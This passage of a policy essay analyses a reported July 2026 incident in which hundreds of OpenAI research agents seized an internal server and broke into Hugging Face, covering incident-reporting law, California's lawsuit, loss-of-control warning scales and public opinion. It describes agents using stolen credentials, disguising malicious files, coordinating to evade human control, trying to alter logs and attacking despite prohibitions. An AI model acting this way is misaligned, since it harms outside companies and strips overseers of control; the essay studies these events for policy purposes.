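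Suppose that all three laws had been in force in July and had covered what happened. The deadline would then have depended on when OpenAI knew enough:

| What starts the clock | California (15 days) | New York (72 hours) | EU Code (5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff learn that agents are using a server to exchange messages | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents control the server | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
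| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. A report due after 20 July would have added little, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Officials in New York or Brussels could have received a report about the server takeover before the intrusion, but only if the law had required companies to report an internal takeover that hurt nobody. A wider definition of a reportable incident would therefore have mattered more than a shorter deadline. Even then, officials would have had at most three days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI not to restart the same models.

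Only OpenAI, as the developer, would have had a duty to report. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, but these laws do not require victims to report. It could have used the channel that California must provide for the public to report voluntarily. European data protection law might separately have required Hugging Face to report if the five customer datasets that the agents accessed contained personal data.

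### Models that never leave the company

The EU's definition is broader than California's, and its Code specifically mentions cyberattacks, but the EU's duties apply only once a developer places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on sale in the EU by 11 July, OpenAI might have had to report what those agents did but not what the other 95% did.

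The boundary is not perfectly clear. An introductory passage in the AI Act exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if people's rights are not affected. A regulator could argue that a process stopped being purely internal when it broke into another company. But a company with five days to decide whether to report would probably prefer the simpler reading, under which it doesn't have to.

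This gap made more sense when people thought of AI mainly as a product, because a model that nobody could buy seemed unable to harm anyone outside the company. But research agents with internet access can harm outsiders even before release, and companies often test them without the safeguards that customers get. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own use indefinitely.

California's SB 53 covers internal models because it defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law therefore applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face, but not to the harm it did. The EU's rules covered that kind of harm, but the model fell outside them. One remedy would be to require a report whenever a model of any kind gains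 unauthorised access to someone else's system. Such access would be much easier to establish than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York may be able to widen its rules without passing another law. Its new office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, but it is uncertain how far these could go beyond the four categories in the Act.

### Investigations and subpoenas

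Governments can respond to an incident in three ways. They can investigate, sue to have a court assign responsibility and order a remedy, or use emergency powers to stop something immediately. After July, American states used the first two.

Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. This was a modest step, but it mattered because companies often delete logs on a schedule, and investigators cannot obtain records that no longer exist. Some weeks later, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

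California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and issued a subpoena. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* linked the subpoena to a series of incidents, not just the July attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the date of service as 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI's first public statement.

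The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the allegation is true, the state, despite its legal powers, has seen less of the raw evidence than METR and Redwood did by agreement.

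### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53. Bonta may have chosen these laws partly because they offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, while in this lawsuit he is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

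The fines could be small, and the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. A court might count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements.

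According to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. This is the most striking allegation, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The other incidents, at least 53 of them, might include further attacks on outsiders, or might mostly be cases where an agent looked up an answer on a forbidden website. The state complains that OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to tell.

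Bonta also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", an allegation that *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) links to OpenAI's security practices. The June alert and the employees' warnings support the claim, but a court will judge it with hindsight. Hindsight is much less of a problem for the allegations about OpenAI's public statements, because the court can compare what the company said about its monitoring with what it was doing at the time.

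Drew Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's break-ins make this a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it is a weaker defence against the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The case may test California's SB 53, under which large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they don't comply with their own published safety frameworks.

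### New rules and missing emergency powers

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, though stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to develop safety recommendations, some of which had been in a tougher bill he vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, thinks the state should have stuck with the earlier bill.

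*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the dilemma of when to regulate. Rules made too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The law did little to provide that information in July. The state learned of the most important incident of the law's first year from a public announcement.

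State duties could also disappear. The Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of separate state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A Senate bill from September 2025 listed loss of control as a kind of incident the Department of Energy might have to evaluate.

AISI, a British government body, disclosed the attacks launched from its hacking tests a week after detecting them, although none of these three laws applied to it.

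None of the three laws gives officials an obvious way to halt a dangerous research run. California's Office of Emergency Services handles disasters, but SB 53 only requires it to review reports and allows it to pass them on. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but that would not stop a model that was never put on the market. A court can issue an urgent order, but only after someone learns of the danger and brings a case. OpenAI had voluntarily paused some of its training twice before California sued.

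An emergency power would need a clear trigger and a short time limit, because officials could misuse it or halt work over a false alarm. It would also need a plan for who calls the company, who can order a shutdown and how to confirm that it worked. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran two exercises simulating a loss of control and found a large gap in knowledge about its consequences.

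### Warning levels

In February 2026, IST proposed a scale that governments could agree on before a crisis. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrowed the idea from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming attack in advance and then watch for them. They chose seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

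| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two signs together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
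| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of the scale because it happened five months after IST published it. The incident looks like Level 1 by location, since the agents were being evaluated and their main model had no customers, but like Level 4 by behaviour. The agents acquired resources with stolen credentials and disguised malicious files. They also coordinated with one another in ways that evaded human control, which IST counts as manipulation. The case therefore shows three signs, along with some concealment and measurable harm.

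The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) offers a way to break the tie, with Ritika Verma explaining that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. OpenAI shut the agents down and locked the main model away, so this test suggests Level 3. Three careful officials could therefore choose three different levels for the same event.

This test is partly unfair, because IST designed the levels to describe the overall state of risk, much as Britain's terrorism threat level does, not to grade single incidents. Officials would still have the same difficulty rating the whole summer, because the scale ranks behaviour in research as less serious than behaviour in real use, but the July agents attacked a real company from inside a research environment. The scale would work better if the lower levels depended on whether a system had affected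 outsiders, wherever it was running.

The levels also need to be tied to actions. If Level 3 meant that developers had to report every unauthorised escape within three days, companies and officials would know what was at stake when they disagreed about an incident's level. The higher levels are less useful for prevention because, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and acting faster than people can respond.

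### Does liability discourage disclosure?

The case for compulsory disclosure is strong because developers hold nearly all the evidence. When reporting is voluntary, the most open company can look like the most dangerous one, as Anthropic does in METR's catalogue. Disclosure can also prompt other developers to check their own records, as OpenAI's announcement apparently prompted Anthropic to do.

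Companies may look less carefully for incidents if what they find can be used against them. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report by not searching its transcripts. New York's wording is a little stricter because the deadline can start before the company formally decides that an incident occurred, but it still depends on facts the company has learned.

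California's lawsuit gives this worry some support. Bonta cites OpenAI's published findings about agents that disabled monitoring, and lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. But he also criticizes OpenAI in the lawsuit for incidents it did not disclose, so withholding information is risky too.

Some invented figures show what a penalty has to achieve. Suppose that disclosing an incident would lead to $10 million in legal costs, and that a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway. If it does, the company pays the same $10 million plus a fine for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will disclose if

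$10 million < 20% × ($10 million + fine)

The fine would have to exceed $40 million, far above California's $1 million maximum. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be enough for any company with turnover above about $1.3 billion, but it does not apply to a model that never reaches the market.

Raising the chance of discovery also works. If a hidden incident had a 60% chance of being discovered, a fine of about $7 million would be enough. Employees are the most likely to reveal one, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That section of the law does not protect someone who goes to an outside safety organisation, which is what OpenAI accuses its dismissed researchers of doing.

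Removing liability altogether would be a mistake. A developer that doesn't pay for damage to outsiders has less reason to stop a risky test, and Hugging Face shouldn't have to pay for damage from OpenAI's test. It seems better to treat the harm and the report separately, as aviation does for near misses. A company would still owe compensation to anyone its agents hurt. It would face no additional fine for an unintentional near miss that it reported promptly, but it would face a very large fine for hiding an incident. The reports would go to a body that does not bring lawsuits. In California, however, the attorney general is the only official who can sue under SB 53 and can also share incident reports with other parts of government. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general.

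Confidentiality makes reporting easier but limits who can learn from the reports. California will publish only anonymised totals, once a year, starting in 2027. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Full publication could expose private data and unfixed security flaws. A regulator could instead send other developers a short warning within days, describing the hazard without naming the company, and release more once the flaws are fixed.

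## How the public and politicians take up a warning

Governments often pass safety laws only after a shock, and many shocks lead to no law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why, using 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Policy tends to change when three things coincide: officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable, for instance after an election.

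A focusing event is a sudden event, such as a plane crash, that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon found that such events rarely change policy by themselves. They usually have to confirm a worry that people already had, or follow similar events. The policies proposed after the event also tend to be older than it, because advocates spend years refining a favourite solution and then wait for a problem to attach it to.

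Thomas Birkland studied four kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997), partly by counting testimony to Congress. The response depended heavily on who was ready to use the event. Seismologists and engineers had plans for reducing earthquake damage, so hearings after earthquakes dealt with prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Bills on oil pollution had been stuck in Congress for over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and a law passed the next year. Nuclear accidents got plenty of attention, but two entrenched camps fought over their meaning.

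A wrong explanation can also prompt a quick response. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress passed new aviation security measures within months. Investigators eventually attributed the explosion to a fuel tank.

The Hugging Face break-in meets most of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it suggested that larger harms were possible, and most officials learned of it when the public did. But it injured nobody and produced no pictures, and most people had probably never heard of the company.

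### Three Mile Island and Sputnik

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of a chest X-ray. A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress.

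The political effects were much larger. Regulators imposed new rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. In CBS News/New York Times polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. But the industry was already declining before the accident, with orders for new reactors dropping from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978.

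The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people treat an accident in a poorly understood technology as a signal of what else might go wrong. This explains the public reaction to Three Mile Island better than the idea that people overreacted to a tiny dose of radiation. On his account, the dose mattered less than the discovery that a core could melt while trained staff misunderstood their instruments.

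People who took the accident seriously still disagreed about what it meant. Supporters of nuclear power pointed out that the containment building had held. Carter's commission blamed training, management and the regulator's attitudes, all of which people could fix. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems, however well people manage them.

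The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 led to a race with the United States. Many Americans concluded that a country able to put a satellite into orbit could also hit them with a nuclear missile. President Dwight Eisenhower was less alarmed, partly because secret spy flights had given him a better idea of Soviet strength. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and the National Science Foundation's budget then rose from $40 million to $134 million.

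The launch also helped people whose proposals had little to do with satellites. Supporters of federal education funding had failed for years to get a large bill through Congress. A Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested calling it a defence bill, and the National Defense Education Act passed in September 1958.

Sputnik was a real warning about Soviet rockets, but many politicians also wrongly concluded that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American satellites later showed that the United States was ahead. People hurried to develop rockets after Sputnik, but became more cautious about nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Much of the difference came from whether they saw the danger in the technology itself or in a rival who had more of it.

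### Opinion before and after July 2026

Americans were already turning against AI before the break-in. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of people in a March Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

To measure the effect of the incident, pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after it. The closest match is a question about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives answers from February, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a May poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

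| Poll | Question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May | Whether AI development is moving too fast | 71% | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (2,140 adults) | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

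The February and September figures are almost the same, which counts against a large shift. A small shift could easily go undetected, because the September poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points and the pollsters offered different answer options. Excluding people who were unsure, the share saying "too fast" falls from 75% in February to 65% in September, but some unsure people would probably have chosen "about right" if pressed. The two polls taken before the incident already differ by eight points.

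Overall confidence in AI was steady too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 46% of people trusted AI to act in the public interest in August 2026, about the same as in late 2024. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The surveys were more than a year and a half apart, so they can't isolate the effect of what happened in July.

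Interviewing the same people again would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a survey of 1,320 adults, 1,241 of whom had also answered the previous round. It ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. If the same people answer another round, researchers could see who changed their minds, although they could not separate the effect of the incident from that of other AI news.

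The polls taken after July show broad concern about control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so people may want to slow down as much because of jobs as because of rogue agents.

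In Kingdon's terms, the public saw a problem, but it did not clearly trust one party more than the other to solve it. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Politicians may therefore see little to gain from making AI safety a priority, even though most voters are concerned about it.

### How long attention lasted

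News coverage is only a rough measure of how long people paid attention. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure on the company to explain what had happened. By 28 July, according to Forlini (2026), the main topic in the AI industry was a possible American ban on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download.

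Hugging Face then revived the subject with a 23-page report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted it with how little OpenAI had published. Coverage increased again on 26 August, when OpenAI and the outside investigators released their findings. Some writers on AI risk thought the findings deserved banner headlines and complained that most newspapers had run only short, routine reports.

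Attention therefore surged after each new disclosure, and the most important facts came out in a later one. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. Anyone who formed an opinion in July and then stopped reading was judging a much smaller event. This gives companies that want less scrutiny a reason to publish slowly. To help people understand an incident, a company should publish as much as it safely can in the first week.

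### Three readings of the break-in

OpenAI presented the incident partly as a sign of what others would also face. It expected such attacks "to become more commonplace" as models got better at hacking (Rowe 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). Other people interpreted the incident in three main ways.

Some, including Klonick and Khlaaf, saw the incident as a containment failure at a careless company. On this view, people made every decision that allowed the attack, from lowering the safeguards to letting a test continue after an alert. Engineers already know how to prevent such failures, and talk of rogue AI makes a negligent operator look like a bystander. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, compares safeguards to seat belts and brakes, which should be in the car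 before anyone drives it.

Others thought the agents were predictably pursuing their task, and that describing them in human terms exaggerated what they did. If developers reward a system for high scores and give it a hacking test, it will hack whatever seems to lead to a higher score. On this view, words like "rogue" don't help predict the behaviour and wrongly suggest that the system has aims of its own. Jon Stokes, a co-founder of the technology site Ars Technica, argued that everything the agents did was to be expected, except possibly their attempts to alter the logs. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the skills that let models attack also let them build defences. He added that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, "which their investors read as a story of how powerful" they are.

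A third group saw the break-in as evidence of misalignment and a reason to slow down. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and thought heeding it would probably require global collaboration. The agents could state the limits of their task and crossed them anyway, and their developer didn't intend this or notice it in time. If companies can't make current models respect limits that the models understand, more capable ones will do more damage when they cross them.

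*A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton's column in Platformer, responds to several reasons people gave for dismissing the incident. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought it was ridiculous to call the incident a marketing stunt, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, harmed a partner and brought in law enforcement. Some people said that software has no intent, and he replied that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. Others said the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. Newton thought this should make people more worried, because the same stories will influence later models.

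His replies are persuasive. Predictable behaviour can still be dangerous, and the victim of a break-in has to make the same repairs whatever was going on inside the attacker. But the replies don't establish that AI development should slow down, because someone could accept all of them and still think better containment is enough.

The readings do make different predictions, which developers could test by running the same models under varied conditions:

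| If the main problem is | Attacks on outsiders should | The most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless containment | Be rare at developers that contain and watch the same kind of agents properly | Security standards and liability |
| Ordinary task-seeking | Nearly stop when every task has a permitted solution and the scoring is clear | Better tasks and rewards |
| A broad disregard for limits | Continue on solvable tasks, outside hacking tests and despite clear prohibitions | Different training, and a slower pace until it works |

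In the experiments so far, OpenAI's models attacked far less often under ChatGPT's instructions and software, which suggests that the setting matters a great deal. But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after a direct prohibition, so a badly worded task can't be the whole explanation. Better containment would not change what a model does when it finds a gap, though OpenAI would still be responsible for leaving one. The case for a slowdown depends on whether models' abilities will grow faster than developers can fix such behaviour, which these experiments can't measure.

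### A true story that sounded like fiction

An exchange with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel accidentally tested how people judge warnings. Before the August report came out, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, described a takeover scenario to Patel as fiction. The scenario was a toned-down version of what OpenAI's agents had actually done, which Greenblatt could not yet reveal. Patel dismissed it as far-fetched, and publicly admitted this once the facts were out.

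The story itself had not become more plausible. Patel had treated his sense of what sounded absurd as evidence, and that sense was wrong. Readers also expect fiction to make sense at every step. They might reject as a clumsy plot what happened in July, when a company restarted its tests without finding out why its agents kept escaping.

However, one scenario coming true doesn't make other scenarios likely. People have invented many stories about AI, and nobody has counted how many of the absurd-sounding ones came true. Patel's experience is a good reason to ask which step of a scenario is impossible before rejecting it, but it is only weak evidence that the next scenario will come true.

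Patel then wrote a popular account of the incident in plain language, often using words we normally use for people. Gary Marcus objected to this style. He also blames OpenAI for the break-in, so a person can hold two of the three readings at once. Patel defended his choice of words. This style is probably better for most readers, as long as the writer says which words describe observed behaviour and which are guesses about motives.

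### Would a bigger shock help?

The website for If Anyone Builds It is pessimistic about how societies respond to shocks. It cites gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in the laboratory and had worried biosecurity experts for years. In August 2025 this research was continuing largely unfettered around the world, and the subject had become more political, even though COVID-19 might have seemed the perfect occasion to stop it, since even a small chance that such work had killed millions would justify a ban. A footnote acknowledges that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

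The website's other example is the invasion of Iraq. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The website suggests that politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them had prepared.

People who draft policies in advance, hoping that an incident will make them possible, therefore share more of this pessimism than it may seem, since they also expect a shock to achieve little without preparation. Birkland's findings on oil spills and hurricanes support that expectation.

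But the Iraq case shows that a prepared proposal can succeed without fitting the event, so it is worth checking whether the proposal would have changed what happened. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a system for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and officials finished its voluntary testing rules shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, both sides of the debate over regulation disliked the result. Vetting before release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack, but a duty to report an internal takeover might have helped. A ban on superintelligence may be wise, but the argument for it rests mostly on forecasts, and supporters weaken it if they present every odd transcript as proof.

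National security officials may also respond to different events than alignment researchers do. A researcher can learn a lot from one line in which an agent admits that an attack is out of scope and then carries on. A security official is more likely to react to a blackout, a theft of model weights or a sudden advance by a rival. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

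Responses to the July incident already differed. Platformer reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese open models because the American government had made companies restrict the hacking abilities of their best models. Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for defence. Meanwhile, members of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack. Neither the alliance nor the restrictions would have improved the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

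If a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American one, Washington would probably have reacted more strongly, perhaps by speeding up AI development, as it sped up its space program after Sputnik in 1957. Researchers who want a different response may do better to describe loss of control as a security problem in its own right. An official with no interest in misalignment still has reason to care that agents read hundreds of OpenAI's stored secrets, because a foreign spy could exploit the same weaknesses.
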